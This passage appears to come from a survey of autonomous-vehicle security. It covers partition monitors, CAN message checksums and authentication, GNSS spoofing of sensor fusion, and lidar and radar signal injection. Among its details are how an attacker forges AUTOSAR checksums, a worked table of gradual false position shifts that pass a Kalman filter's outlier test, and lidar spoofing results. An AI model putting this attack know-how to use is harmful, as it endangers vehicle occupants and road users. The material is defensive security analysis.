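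Cheng and colleagues simulated five combinations of simultaneous failures, and the guards identified the true sources every time. A component that had really failed took an average of 893 milliseconds to recover, and one that was only affected by another took 296 milliseconds to return to normal. Since components recover in order, the delays add up:

| Components that failed | Time until all were normal | Distance at 50 km/h |
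|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 1.48 s | 21 m |
| Path planning, fusion and object tracking | 2.02 s | 28 m |
| Path planning, fusion, object tracking and motion planning | 2.70 s | 37 m |

These times assume hot backups, which are already running when needed. The simulation allowed 650 milliseconds for switching to one, a figure based on how long a program took to start in another test. Keeping a second copy of every component ready would use memory and processing power that the car might need for driving.

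#### The attack, the crash and the recovery time

Cheng and colleagues tested the guards on data recorded during road tests in Japan. In one 200-second run, an attacker who had entered the localization partition used up its memory after 80 seconds. Without Guardauto, position messages, which had been arriving about every 75 milliseconds, became less frequent. In the other run, the researchers crashed the fusion component, which stopped sending messages. Guardauto detected both problems and restored normal service.

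Recovery was slow because the backups had to start cold. On average, 4.64 seconds passed between the start of recovery and the backup's first message, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 64 metres. Detecting the problem took additional time. Starting a container took only 0.47 seconds, and starting a program inside it took 0.64 seconds. Much of the rest came from a conflict between the commands to start the backup and to stop the failed partition. Cheng and colleagues found that a slight delay between the commands cut this part from seconds to hundreds of milliseconds, so recovery could be much faster in an improved version.

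The guards added little delay in normal operation. The average delay of a localization message rose from 0.38 to 0.61 milliseconds because messages now crossed between partitions. For larger messages, which already took longer, the average delay changed by less than 5 percent.

The tests show that Guardauto can recover from an obvious failure, but they are weak evidence that it can detect a careful intruder. Exhausting the memory and crashing a component both disrupt the flow of messages, and an ordinary resource limit or timeout should catch them. An intruder who altered positions inside an existing process, as in the AVGuardian experiment, might not start any new process, use much more memory or make unusual system calls. The break-in itself could leave traces in the system calls, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this. Because the tests used recorded data, they also could not show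 what a car would have done during the interruption.

Cheng and colleagues assume that Guardauto's host operating system and hypervisor, the software that keeps the virtual machines apart, are secure. The guards run in a privileged part of the same system, so an intruder who took it over could switch them off. Cheng and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on sensors, so a false lidar echo could pass through all eight components without raising an alarm.

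The Guardauto paper does not report how often the guards raise false alarms, which is a serious omission for a system that restarts parts of a moving car. If each of the eight guards made one check a second and one check in 100,000 gave a false alarm, the car would restart a healthy component about every three and a half hours of driving. Guardauto can require several suspicious results in a row before it acts, which should reduce false alarms but also delays the response to a real attack.

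### Work since Guardauto

Published work since 2020 seems to have advanced isolation and safe stopping more than intrusion detection. Belluardo and colleagues moved Apollo's control module from Linux to Erika, a much smaller operating system for cars, and used a hypervisor to isolate the two systems from each other. A smaller operating system gives attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit and makes timing more predictable. They also planned to move Apollo's Guardian module, but their prototype contained only the control module. They tested it with a driving simulator and measured delays but not resistance to attacks.

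Around the same time as Guardauto, Bijlsma, Buriachevskyi and colleagues addressed the possibility that the monitor itself fails in *A Distributed Safety Mechanism using Middleware and Hypervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*. They spread several layers of monitoring over different processors, with the most critical layer on the most reliable hardware. The monitors also test one another with questions that have known answers, like a question-and-answer watchdog. In experiments with Apollo and a simulator, the system detected injected faults and stopped the car safely. The experiments did not test an intruder who gives the right answers while altering the driving data.

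*Harness* (2025) protects vehicle controls from the car's Android entertainment system, which often has permission to operate some of them. It places the trusted software that needs this access in a small protected area and treats the rest of Android as untrusted. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the vehicle's controls through the entertainment system, but it does not check the data inside a driving stack.

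Autoware has also changed considerably since Cheng and colleagues used it. According to Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the designers at first left fail-safe behaviour, redundancy and system monitoring for later, but Autoware 2.0 now has packages for all three. Developers are still adding basic timing checks, such as the reusable timeout check from December 2025 recorded in ROS Index's *autoware utils diagnostics*. *A Runtime Verification Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a tool that records Autoware in simulation and checks the recording afterwards. This can help engineers find defects before a drive but, despite the tool's name, cannot stop an attack during one.

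Apollo and Autoware are open platforms, so their documentation does not establish what production cars contain, but it does show a difficulty for any isolated design, because the partitions must still exchange data for the car to drive. In the prototype by Belluardo and colleagues, the control module runs on its own operating system but receives its trajectory from the planner on Linux. An intruder in the planner could send a dangerous trajectory through this permitted channel, in the right format and on time. Autoware 2.0's design includes a selector that would check trajectories before the car follows one, but according to Autoware's *Architecture design*, the selector does not yet run in version 2.0.0.

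## Messages inside the vehicle: checksums and authentication

After the driving stack chooses a steering angle, the command must reach the small computer that turns the wheels. A modern car has dozens of these computers, called electronic control units, and many of them exchange data over a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Bosch released the CAN standard in 1986, long before cars had internet connections. CAN is now in all vehicles, according to *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 150 papers on CAN security.

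### How the CAN bus works

The control units on a CAN bus share one pair of wires, and every unit can read every message. A standard message carries up to 64 bits of data and an identifier that shows what the data are, such as a steering command. It carries no proof of who sent it. Normally only one unit uses a given identifier, but the bus does not stop another unit from using it. If two units start sending at the same moment, the message with the lower identifier goes first, so urgent messages have low identifiers.

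CAN also disconnects units that repeatedly fail to transmit. When a unit detects a damaged message, it sends an error signal that interrupts the message. Each failed transmission adds 8 to the sender's error count, and a unit whose count passes 255 stops communicating, which takes 32 failures in a row if the count starts at zero. This keeps a defective unit from disrupting the bus indefinitely, but errors caused by an attacker also raise the count. Serag and colleagues describe attacks that deliberately disturb a healthy unit's messages until it is disconnected.

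An attacker first needs access to the bus. *CAN Disabler* (2026) describes earlier demonstrations in which researchers sent forged messages from an added device and from reprogrammed control units, including one with a mobile phone connection. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2022 theft of a Toyota RAV4 through an attack on its CAN bus.

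### Checksums, counters and timeouts

CAN hardware checks each message for damage on the wires, but it does not detect values that change in a faulty register or in the software that packs and unpacks messages. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, therefore specifies end-to-end protection, in which the sending program adds control data to the message and the receiving program checks that data.

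The control data include a data ID, which identifies the kind of message, a counter that rises by one with each message, and a checksum. The checksum is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), the remainder of a division. Suppose the steering value is 1101 in binary and the checksum has three bits. The sender appends three zeros and divides 1101000 by an agreed number, here 1011. In this kind of division, each subtraction writes a 1 wherever two bits differ. The remainder is 001, so the sender transmits 1101 followed by 001. If noise changes the value to 1001, the receiver repeats the division, gets 110 instead of 001 and detects the error. AUTOSAR's checksums have between 8 and 64 bits, and they cover the counter and data ID as well as the data.

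Suppose the driving computer keeps sending a steering angle of 2 degrees. The last message had a counter value of 41, and the engineers have set the receiver to accept an increase of up to three.

| What happens next | Angle | Counter | Checksum | Receiver's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next message arrives normally | 2° | 42 | Match | OK |
| Noise flips a bit | 34° | 42 | Mismatch | Error |
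| The old message arrives again | 2° | 41 | Match | Repeated |
| One message goes missing | 2° | 43 | Match | OK, some lost |
| Four messages go missing | 2° | 46 | Match | Wrong sequence |
| Nothing arrives | None | None | None | No new data |
| An attacker sends a false message | 20° | 42 | Match | OK |

The receiving program determines the response to each check result. For example, it might keep the previous angle after one error and request a safe stop after a timeout.

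The false message passes because the attacker calculated a checksum for it. The formula is public, and autosar-e2e, a freely available library, applies it to any data and data ID. In the four-bit example, an attacker who wants the receiver to accept 1001 sends 110 as its checksum. The counter makes things slightly worse, because when the genuine message 42 arrives a moment later, the receiver has already accepted a message with that number and labels the genuine one a repeat.

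AUTOSAR lists "masquerading", in which a receiver accepts non-authentic information as authentic, among the faults that these checks can detect. The data ID and checksum work well when a fault delivers the wrong message, but they don't help when someone deliberately copies the right data ID.

### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code takes the place of the public formula with one that also needs a secret key. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) calls its version SecOC. The sender calculates

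code = first *n* bits of MAC(*K*; data ID, data, freshness value)

where *K* is the secret key, usually of at least 128 bits, and the freshness value is a counter or timestamp that only ever increases. The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation. An attacker can change the angle to 20 degrees but, without *K*, cannot work out the code that belongs to it. SecOC does not hide the angle, however. As *CINNAMON* (2021) notes, it does not prevent attackers from gathering information by listening to the bus.

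The freshness value blocks replayed messages, much as the time in AVGuardian's signatures does. To save space, AUTOSAR's CAN profile sends only the last 4 bits of a 64-bit freshness value, and the receiver works out the rest. Suppose the value is a counter and the receiver has just accepted message number 1,000. If someone replays that message, the receiver takes its number to be 1,016, the next one with the same last four bits. The message's authentication code was computed for 1,000, so the check fails. AUTOSAR also allows a profile with no freshness value, for systems that cannot keep one synchronised, but a recorded message then stays valid for as long as the key does.

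An attacker can still guess an authentication code. The chance of guessing a code of *n* bits is 1 in 2^*n*, which is about 1 in 17 million for 24 bits and 1 in 268 million for the 28 bits of the CAN profile. At 1,000 guesses a second, a correct guess would take an average of 4.7 hours with 24 bits and 3.1 days with 28. The attacker's odds improve a little if the receiver tries several freshness values in case it has missed some messages. A single success would usually change one steering command until the next genuine one arrived, and thousands of failed codes should have raised an alarm long before that. A 28-bit checksum would also miss about 1 in 268 million randomly scrambled messages, but an attacker can calculate the correct checksum for a forged message instead of guessing it.

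#### What authentication costs

Authentication under the CAN profile takes up half the data space in a standard message, with 28 bits for the code and 4 for freshness. The US standards institute NIST generally considers codes of 64 bits or more safe against guessing, but a 64-bit code would fill the whole space and leave no room for data such as the steering angle. A carmaker can send the code in a separate message, but this adds traffic and makes the receiver wait for both messages. Calculating the codes also causes delay, because control units have modest processors and may have to authenticate every message they send and receive.

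Managing keys is probably the hardest part of message authentication. Every unit that checks messages needs a key, and if it shares that key with the sender, it can also create valid authentication codes. An attacker who breaks into one receiver may therefore be able to forge the sender's commands. A replacement part also needs the right keys before the rest of the car will accept its messages.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes a representative design rather than a real product. The gateway in this design authenticates safety-relevant messages with keys that are different in every car and never leave a hardware security module, a protected part of the chip. Commands to the interior lights are not authenticated because a false one would do little harm. But the privileged diagnostic functions are protected by a separate secret that is stored in ordinary firmware and is the same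 in every car of that type, so an attacker who extracted it from one car could use it on all of them.

Serag and colleagues describe a way to avoid sharing keys so widely. A central monitor holds a different key for each control unit and checks every message for them. If a message's authentication code is wrong, the monitor uses CAN's own error handling to send an error signal before the message ends, and the other units discard the message. However, this makes the monitor a valuable target for attackers.

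### openpilot and Toyota

Some of the best public evidence on which cars authenticate their steering commands comes from openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai. An owner connects a comma device to the car's network, and openpilot replaces the lane-keeping camera's steering messages with its own. Openpilot does not have the carmakers' authentication keys, so a car that obeys its commands either does not authenticate them or does so ineffectively.

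Comma's *Supported Cars* has 332 entries and also names 11 Toyota, Lexus and Subaru models that openpilot does not support because of "a new message authentication method". Software can control the steering in both groups, so authentication seems to make the difference. This comparison tests the network rather than a complete attack, since the owner installs the device by hand. Openpilot also limits the commands it sends, in its software and in its CAN adapter (*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, 2022), but an attacker's device would not have to.

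The Toyota protection held until researchers obtained the keys from a 2021 model-year car, as *My car, My keys* (Melching and Hogan, 2024) reports. Hackaday identified the car as a RAV4 Prime. Each vehicle had its own keys, and with the right key, openpilot could produce messages that the car accepted. The researchers exploited a weakness in how the car protected its keys and did not have to break the authentication code itself.

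*Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*, a community record by optskug that runs to August 2026, reports that owners have since obtained keys for several other models, including the US-made Sienna. Owners still cannot obtain keys for most newer models. The record also describes experiments on a 2024 RAV4 Prime and a Chinese-made 2026 Sienna, in which owners altered the steering unit's software so that it no longer checked the codes. Authentication therefore depends on protecting the receiver from tampering as well as keeping the key secret.

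### Authentication in 2025 and 2026 models

There seems to be no public figure for the share of new cars that authenticate their driving commands. The openpilot records give a partial picture, and it is mixed:

| Maker | Recent models | Result with openpilot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda and Acura | 2026 CR-V, Passport and MDX | Works | *Supported Cars* |
| Toyota | 2025 RAV4 | Works | *Supported Cars* |
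| Toyota | 2025 Camry | Refused because of authentication | *Supported Cars* |
| Ford | 2025 Mustang Mach-E | Refused because of authentication | Forum users |
| GM | Newer cars with its Global B electronics | Incompatible | optskug |

The Ford entry is based on posts by AjzRide and Aubury (2025), two members of an owners' forum. It is consistent with comma's list, which shows support for the Mach-E only up to 2024. optskug dates Ford's scheme to the 2023 Super Duty truck. Even within one company, whether a car authenticates its messages can depend on the model and the country. Toyota's Corolla Cross has authentication in the United States but apparently not in Taiwan.

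A car on this list may still authenticate some messages. On the 2026 CR-V, for example, openpilot controls the steering but leaves speed to Honda's own cruise control, so the car's place on the list is little evidence of whether its braking commands are authenticated. A car missing from the list may also have no authentication. Comma does not support most BMW and Mercedes models because they use a different network, FlexRay. The list covers cars that people can buy and modify, and does not show how robotaxis protect their internal messages.

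### Network intrusion detection

Intrusion detection can add some protection to a car without authentication by monitoring the bus for messages that do not fit. Serag and colleagues list checks on a message's identifier and length, the range of its values, and its consistency with earlier messages and other sensors. A detector can also check timing. If the steering command normally arrives 100 times a second and an attacker adds a false one after each, the detector counts 200. An attacker who first forces the genuine sender off the bus can keep the rate at 100, although the errors needed to do that may be noticeable.

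Judging the values is harder because the detector has to know what the car is doing: a steering angle of 20 degrees is normal in a car park but dangerous on a motorway. Serag and colleagues conclude that modelling the whole vehicle well enough remains difficult. On a bus with 2,000 messages a second, a detector that wrongly flags one in a million would raise about seven false alarms an hour. That may be acceptable for a log that engineers read later, but not for a system that blocks messages while the car is moving. A wrong authentication code is much clearer evidence of a bad message, so it suits automatic blocking better.

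Detection is still useful alongside authentication, because authentication does not keep the bus working. An attacker can flood the bus with high-priority messages until steering commands cannot get through. The receiver's timeout will detect the loss, as it would after a broken wire, but cannot restore the commands. Researchers have paid this problem little attention. Of the 107 papers with defences in the survey by Serag and colleagues, 88 focused mainly on message integrity and only 5 on availability. The survey also found that newer vehicle networks share most of CAN's underlying weaknesses, so replacing CAN with one of them would not be enough.

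### Authentic but false messages

A compromised control unit that holds the right key can send false commands with valid authentication codes. *A Survey and Comparative Analysis of Security Properties of CAN Authentication Protocols* compared 15 designs and found that they mostly defend against outsiders and remain vulnerable to threats from inside the network. *CAN Disabler* proposes hardware in each unit's CAN controller that would block unauthorised messages even after malware has infected the unit. This could stop an infected radio from sending steering commands, but not an infected driving computer, which has to be able to send them.

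An authenticated message can be unsafe even if its sender has not been compromised. If false sensor data make the stop line appear too far away, as in the earlier braking example, the driving computer requests too little braking. It adds a correct authentication code to the request, and the brake unit's check correctly confirms that the driving computer sent it.

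## Position: satellite spoofing and the tests inside sensor fusion

A false satellite position can reach the driving stack in a correctly authenticated message, so the car has to check the position against its other sensors and its map.

### How a car finds its lane

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals from several satellites. Corrections from ground stations can make it accurate to a few centimetres, but signals that bounce off buildings or slow down in the atmosphere still cause much larger errors. An inertial sensor needs no outside signal, but its small errors add up, so a position based on it alone drifts. A lidar locator finds the place on a stored map that best fits the latest laser scan. Rain, fog or an outdated map can spoil the match. Some cars match camera images to a map instead.

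Sensor fusion combines these sources. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) describes how Baidu's Apollo fuses 200 inertial measurements, five lidar positions and one satellite position every second. In Baidu's road tests, the resulting position had an error of about 5 centimetres.

Apollo needs that precision because its perception module detects only obstacles, so lane-keeping depends on localization. The controller steers towards the centre of the mapped lane. If the estimated position is half a metre too far right, the car moves half a metre left of the real centre, even if its cameras work perfectly.

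### One cycle of a Kalman filter

Most fused localization uses a Kalman filter, which repeatedly updates an estimate and its uncertainty. For the car's sideways position alone, the filter stores an estimate *x* and its variance *P*, the square of its typical error.

- **Predict.** The filter shifts *x* by the motion that the inertial sensor measured. It also increases *P* a little, because that measurement is imperfect.
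- **Compare.** A new position reading *z* arrives with its own variance *R*. The filter calculates the difference *z − x* and the variance it should expect in that difference, *S = P + R*.
- **Correct.** The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading, to *x + K(z − x)*, where *K = P/S*. It then reduces *P* to *(1 − K)P*.

If the estimate is uncertain, *K* is large and the reading counts for a lot. If the reading is uncertain, *K* is small.

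Before the correction, the filter tests whether the reading is an outlier. It calculates (*z − x*)² / *S* and usually treats the reading as an outlier if the result is above 3.841. Genuine readings with normally distributed errors give a result above that value 5 percent of the time. Engineers added the test to deal with occasional very noisy readings, such as a satellite signal reflected from a tower block, not to stop an attacker who can choose the size of the error.

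Suppose the prediction puts the car in the centre of its lane with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and satellite readings have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. *S* is then 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. A sudden jump of 2 metres gives 2² / 0.25 = 16, so the filter discards it, but it accepts any difference below about 0.98 metres.

An attacker could instead start with a false shift of 0.5 metres and add 0.3 metres each time. If the uncertainty of the estimate grows back to 0.3 metres before each reading, *K* stays at 0.36.

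| Reading | False shift | Error already in the estimate | Test value | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0 m | 1.0 | 0.18 m |
| 2 | 0.8 m | 0.18 m | 1.5 | 0.40 m |
| 3 | 1.1 m | 0.40 m | 1.9 | 0.65 m |
| 4 | 1.4 m | 0.65 m | 2.2 | 0.92 m |
| 5 | 1.7 m | 0.92 m | 2.4 | 1.20 m |
| 6 | 2.0 m | 1.20 m | 2.5 | 1.49 m |

The sixth reading is wrong by 2 metres, an error the filter rejected before. It now passes because the estimate has already moved 1.2 metres towards it.

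Lidar normally prevents this. A lidar position with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, arriving just after the first false reading, would have a *K* of 0.85 and cut the error from 0.18 to about 0.03 metres. If bad weather raised the lidar's standard deviation to 1 metre, *K* would be only 0.05 and nearly all the error would remain. The outlier test can then help the attacker, because if accurate lidar returned after the fifth reading, its test value would be about 21 and the filter would discard the true position.

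### FusionRipper

Engineers generally expected fusion to defeat satellite spoofing. To test this, Shen, Won and colleagues ran Apollo's fusion software on a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California, and searched for the most damaging series of false positions in each ten-second period. In 76 percent of the periods, no series could move the software's position estimate by 0.9 metres, roughly enough to put a car off a local road. In 14 percent, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres. With artificial data without sensor noise, it never moved by more than 8 centimetres.

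The vulnerable periods occurred mostly when both the filter and the lidar locator reported high uncertainty. Satellite readings then dominated the corrections, the error grew exponentially, and the outlier test began to reject the lidar positions.

An attacker outside the car cannot see these uncertainties, so the researchers designed an attack, FusionRipper, that relies on their visible effect. The attacker follows the car while applying a small, constant false shift until the car moves noticeably sideways in its lane, then increases the shift rapidly.

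The researchers tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a Korean dataset. Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, the attack shifted the position estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts, and into oncoming traffic in at least 91.3 percent. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. On the Apollo drive, random false positions succeeded only 3.7 percent of the time, and a rapidly growing shift that did not wait for a vulnerable moment succeeded 10.1 percent of the time.

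These figures assume the best attack settings, which an attacker would not know in advance. When the researchers chose the settings from other drives, average success fell to 84.2 percent for leaving the road and 80.7 percent for entering the opposite lane. They also fed the false positions directly into the software, without transmitting a signal or using a real car. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two other fusion programs, but random false positions could also force a car using either program off the road in more than 95 percent of attempts, so these results are weak evidence about well-tuned systems. The fusion software of companies such as Waymo was not available to test.

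The researchers told 29 companies about the problem. According to an article by the study's first author in Synced (2021), 17 had started to investigate it and one was working on a fix.

In 2025, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *The Ghost Navigator* that spoofing works better when the car is accelerating or cruising at high speed. Attacks timed to these moments succeeded more often and much faster than the earlier method, both on Apollo's fusion software and on a second system, Shenlan. These moments are also easier to predict than before, because an attacker driving behind can see the car pull away from a junction but cannot see the filter's variance.

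### Why the attack is hard on a real road

The attacker first has to make the receiver switch from the real signals to the false ones. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes a method called carry-off, in which the false signals start aligned with the real ones and slowly strengthen until the receiver follows them. An abrupt switch could interrupt the position or make it jump, and the outlier test is good at catching jumps.

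Precision is a larger obstacle. FusionRipper's simulations assumed that the attacker could place the false position with a typical error of 6 centimetres, which requires tracking the moving car almost as accurately as the car tracks itself. With an error of 17 centimetres, the success rate fell to 84.3 percent for forcing the car off the road and 74.2 percent for forcing it into the opposite lane. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude in their 2025 survey of sensor attacks that real spoofing is often accurate only to about a metre, a far larger error than those simulated. They identify the need to keep the false signal going without a break as the main bottleneck.

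There is little evidence about how fusion changes these odds. The survey found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system with sensor fusion.

Still, an attacker who overcomes these problems is hard to detect from position data alone. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that a false track can evade fusion filters if it agrees with the car's actual motion and follows real roads. The attacker often needs to know the car's route and destination to create such a track.

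### Checking the position against lane markings

A camera can measure how far the car is from the painted lines on either side. Driver-assistance systems have long used this measurement to stay in lane, but it can't identify which road the car is on, so highly automated systems did not generally use it for localization. That makes it a useful independent check. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence based on it, called LD3.

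LD3 calculates the distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and the map, and once from the camera. It then keeps a running total of the disagreement:

new total = max(0, old total + |difference| − 0.6 m)

LD3 raises the alarm when the total exceeds 0.1 metres. In normal driving, the two distances always agreed to within 0.6 metres, so the total stayed at zero. If they differ by 0.64 metres, each check adds 0.04 metres to the total, and the third check raises the alarm. At 20 checks a second, that takes about a tenth of a second. The Kalman filter's test compares each reading separately with an estimate that the attacker has already shifted, whereas LD3 adds up small disagreements with a source that satellite spoofing does not affect.

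The researchers applied FusionRipper at 562 points in four recorded drives on local roads and motorways. LD3 detected every attack before the car would have touched a lane line, with no false alarms. It also detected all 98 simulated attacks on a 25-kilometre drive at night.

When LD3 detects an attack, it stops the car in its lane, but the car still needs to steer while it brakes. When the researchers let it steer by the false position, more than 75 percent of the attacks on one motorway drive still pushed it out of its lane. LD3 therefore combines the camera's position with the fused one while braking, and gives less weight to whichever is further from the lane centre. With this addition, the car stopped inside its lane in every case.

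Shen, Luo and colleagues also tried LD3 on a full-size self-driving chassis in a car park. The chassis stopped within about 10 centimetres of the lane centre with LD3, but without it strayed more than 2 metres before someone pressed the emergency button. The runs were at walking and jogging pace, and the lane position came from the map and the chassis's true location instead of a camera, so they tested LD3's response better than its detection.

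LD3 has gaps:

- **Missing markings.** It switches itself off where the map shows no lane lines, as at most junctions. Only 0.8 percent of the recorded FusionRipper attacks succeeded in such places, but that attack could not choose its moment. The project page for *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) lists pulling away from a standstill and accelerating out of a turn among the weak moments, and both are common at junctions.
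- **Careful attackers.** Someone who knew the thresholds and could control the estimate precisely could shift it by 0.7 metres without an alarm, or by up to 1.29 metres at a moment when the lane camera was also wrong. The larger figure is close to the 1.3 metres that counted as a successful attack on local roads.
- **Errors along the road.** Lane lines run parallel to the car's path, so they don't reveal that it is 10 metres further forward than it should be, which matters if it relies on mapped stop lines.

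Satellite positions can also be checked against the car's own motion. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a detector that compares the distance moved according to the satellites with the distance measured by on-board sensors, and uses a neural network to judge how the mismatch develops. On two sets of data from real vehicles, the detector scored 0.95 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. Such checks depend on how accurately the software models the car. When Shen, Luo and colleagues adapted a check designed for drones and small robots, it did little better than guessing, partly because its motion model was wrong by about a metre after one second on a winding route.

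### Interference on the roads in 2026

Wars and military tension have made satellite interference common in some places. The National's *How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels* (2026) reports that during the Iran war, phones and navigation systems in the United Arab Emirates and neighbouring countries showed false locations, which disrupted delivery riders and commuters. Autogo began commercial robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi on March 13, during this interference. Its parent company, K2, said the cars compare satellite positions with cameras and lidar, discard false ones and continue on the remaining sensors. K2 published no measurements, and a safety officer was on board when the newspaper tried the service. The interference was also not aimed at the cars, and a position that jumps across the city is much easier to reject than one that drifts sideways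 by half a metre.

GPS disruption surged in Poland in the summer of 2026, as China Daily's *Positioning service fails in Poland as GPS jams* (2026) reported from a national monitoring station. Spider's Web's *Nowa fala ataków na sygnał GPS w Polsce. Nie ufajcie nawigacji* (2026) describes a report by Polish researchers, who found that Russian equipment could affect aircraft at cruising altitude over more than two-thirds of the country. Buildings, hills and the curve of the Earth shield cars from distant transmitters, though the article still warns drivers to trust their eyes when the navigation conflicts with what they see. Transmitters can also be closer to the road. In ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, the Estonian researcher Ivo Müürsepp says that a small portable jammer can block signals over tens or a few hundred metres.

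These reports show that robotaxis have to work without reliable satellite positions. None of them describes a self-driving car leaving its lane because of a false signal, or shows that anyone has carried out an attack like FusionRipper on a public road.

### Authenticated satellite signals

Receivers can check the radio signal itself for signs of spoofing. One sign is a sudden rise in power. Another, which a receiver with several antennas can detect, is that all the signals come from one direction instead of from across the sky. Shen, Won and colleagues note that more advanced spoofers can get around some of these checks, and extra antennas add cost.

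Authentication makes forgery much harder. In July 2025, Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, began a free service called OSNMA that adds authentication codes to the satellites' navigation messages. The satellites release each key only after sending the codes made with it, so a receiver can check the codes but a forger cannot calculate them in time. A car benefits only if its receiver supports the service.

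Chimera, a scheme designed for GPS, authenticates the signal at intervals. Between authentications, the car has to determine without Chimera whether to use the satellite position. Earlier designs use inertial and wheel sensors for this, and *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) adds lidar.

Authentication does not stop jamming, and it is weaker against meaconing, in which an attacker records real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them slightly later, because the copied signals contain genuine codes. On a CAN bus, a counter or timestamp exposes an old message, but a satellite receiver measures distance by the signal's arrival time, so a delay of only 10 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 3 metres.

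## Sensor signals: false readings in lidar, radar and cameras

Lidar and radar also convert a signal's travel time into a distance, but they transmit the signal themselves and detect its echo. A camera only records the light that enters its lens. All three must accept energy from outside, so a false signal can enter by the same route as a real one.

### How the sensors measure

A lidar fires a short laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is *d = ct/2*, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away. The lidar repeats this in thousands of directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of points. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a new lidar chip, points out that an ordinary receiver cannot distinguish a real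 echo from any other light that arrives while it is measuring. If a false pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar may place the point at 15 metres.

Car radar usually transmits a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. If the frequency rises by 15 megahertz every microsecond, an echo from a car 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond, 5 megahertz below the frequency then being transmitted. A false signal 6 megahertz below that frequency appears to come from 60 metres away.

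A camera measures brightness and colour, and software has to work out the distance. With two cameras side by side, it can use *Z = fB/s*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *s* is the object's shift between the two images. If *f* is 1,000 and *B* is 0.3 metres, a shift of 10 pixels means the object is 30 metres away.

### What the self-tests cover

Sensors usually check their own condition while they run. Designs vary, but these are typical tests:

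| Test | What it looks for | Typical cause | Result during a careful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | Missing light, or strong reflections from the sensor's own window | Mud or snow | Window clear |
| Temperature | Values outside the working range | Failed cooling | Normal |
| Dead pixels | Cells that never change or don't fit their neighbours | Ageing | All cells respond |
| Lost packets | Gaps in the numbering of data packets | Loose cable | All packets arrive |

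The attack passes integrity checks because the sensor measures the false light correctly and then adds valid packet numbers and checksums to the result.

Crude attacks are easier to notice. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that any signal above a sensor's range produces the same maximum output. A very bright light therefore leaves a patch of identical white pixels, which software can detect.

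An attacker may also be able to disturb the self-tests. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that electromagnetic interference can affect a lidar's laser receiver, the parts that steer its beam and its internal monitoring sensors, even after strict compatibility testing. A self-test that relies on one of those monitoring sensors could raise a false alarm or, in principle, miss a real fault. Wires inside a sensor can pick up the interference by acting as aerials, especially when their length is close to a quarter of the signal's wavelength.

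### False objects in the point cloud

Early attacks could add only a few dozen or a few hundred points to a lidar's picture, so researchers searched for small patterns that a neural network would mistake for a car. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine lidars and found that attackers no longer needed such patterns. Their paper, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2024. Using better optics and electronics, they added more than 6,000 points to the picture of an older lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16, from up to 10 metres away. Imitating a car close ahead takes only about 2,000. They could also arrange the points into the shape of a car, a person or a piece of text.

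To place a false point precisely, the attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. This is possible with the VLP-16 because it fires in a regular pattern. Many newer lidars vary the interval between pulses at random, originally to prevent interference between lidars on neighbouring cars. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres, so the points of a false car are scattered along the line of sight. The team measured injection on seven lidars and could choose the pattern of false points only on the VLP-16.

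They then added the measured timing errors to false cars in recorded scenes, to see whether detectors would still recognise them. The results depended heavily on the training data, even though the network design was the same:

| Training data | Attack success, regular timing | Average success, random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
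| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The nuScenes detector could recognise a car from as few as 10 points. This helps it find cars that are mostly hidden, but also makes it easy to fool. The test favoured the attacker, because it counted any detection that overlapped the intended position as a success. How well the attack works also depends on the amount of randomness. With the small variation measured on RoboSense's Helios lidar, the attack still fooled the Apollo detector 48 percent of the time.

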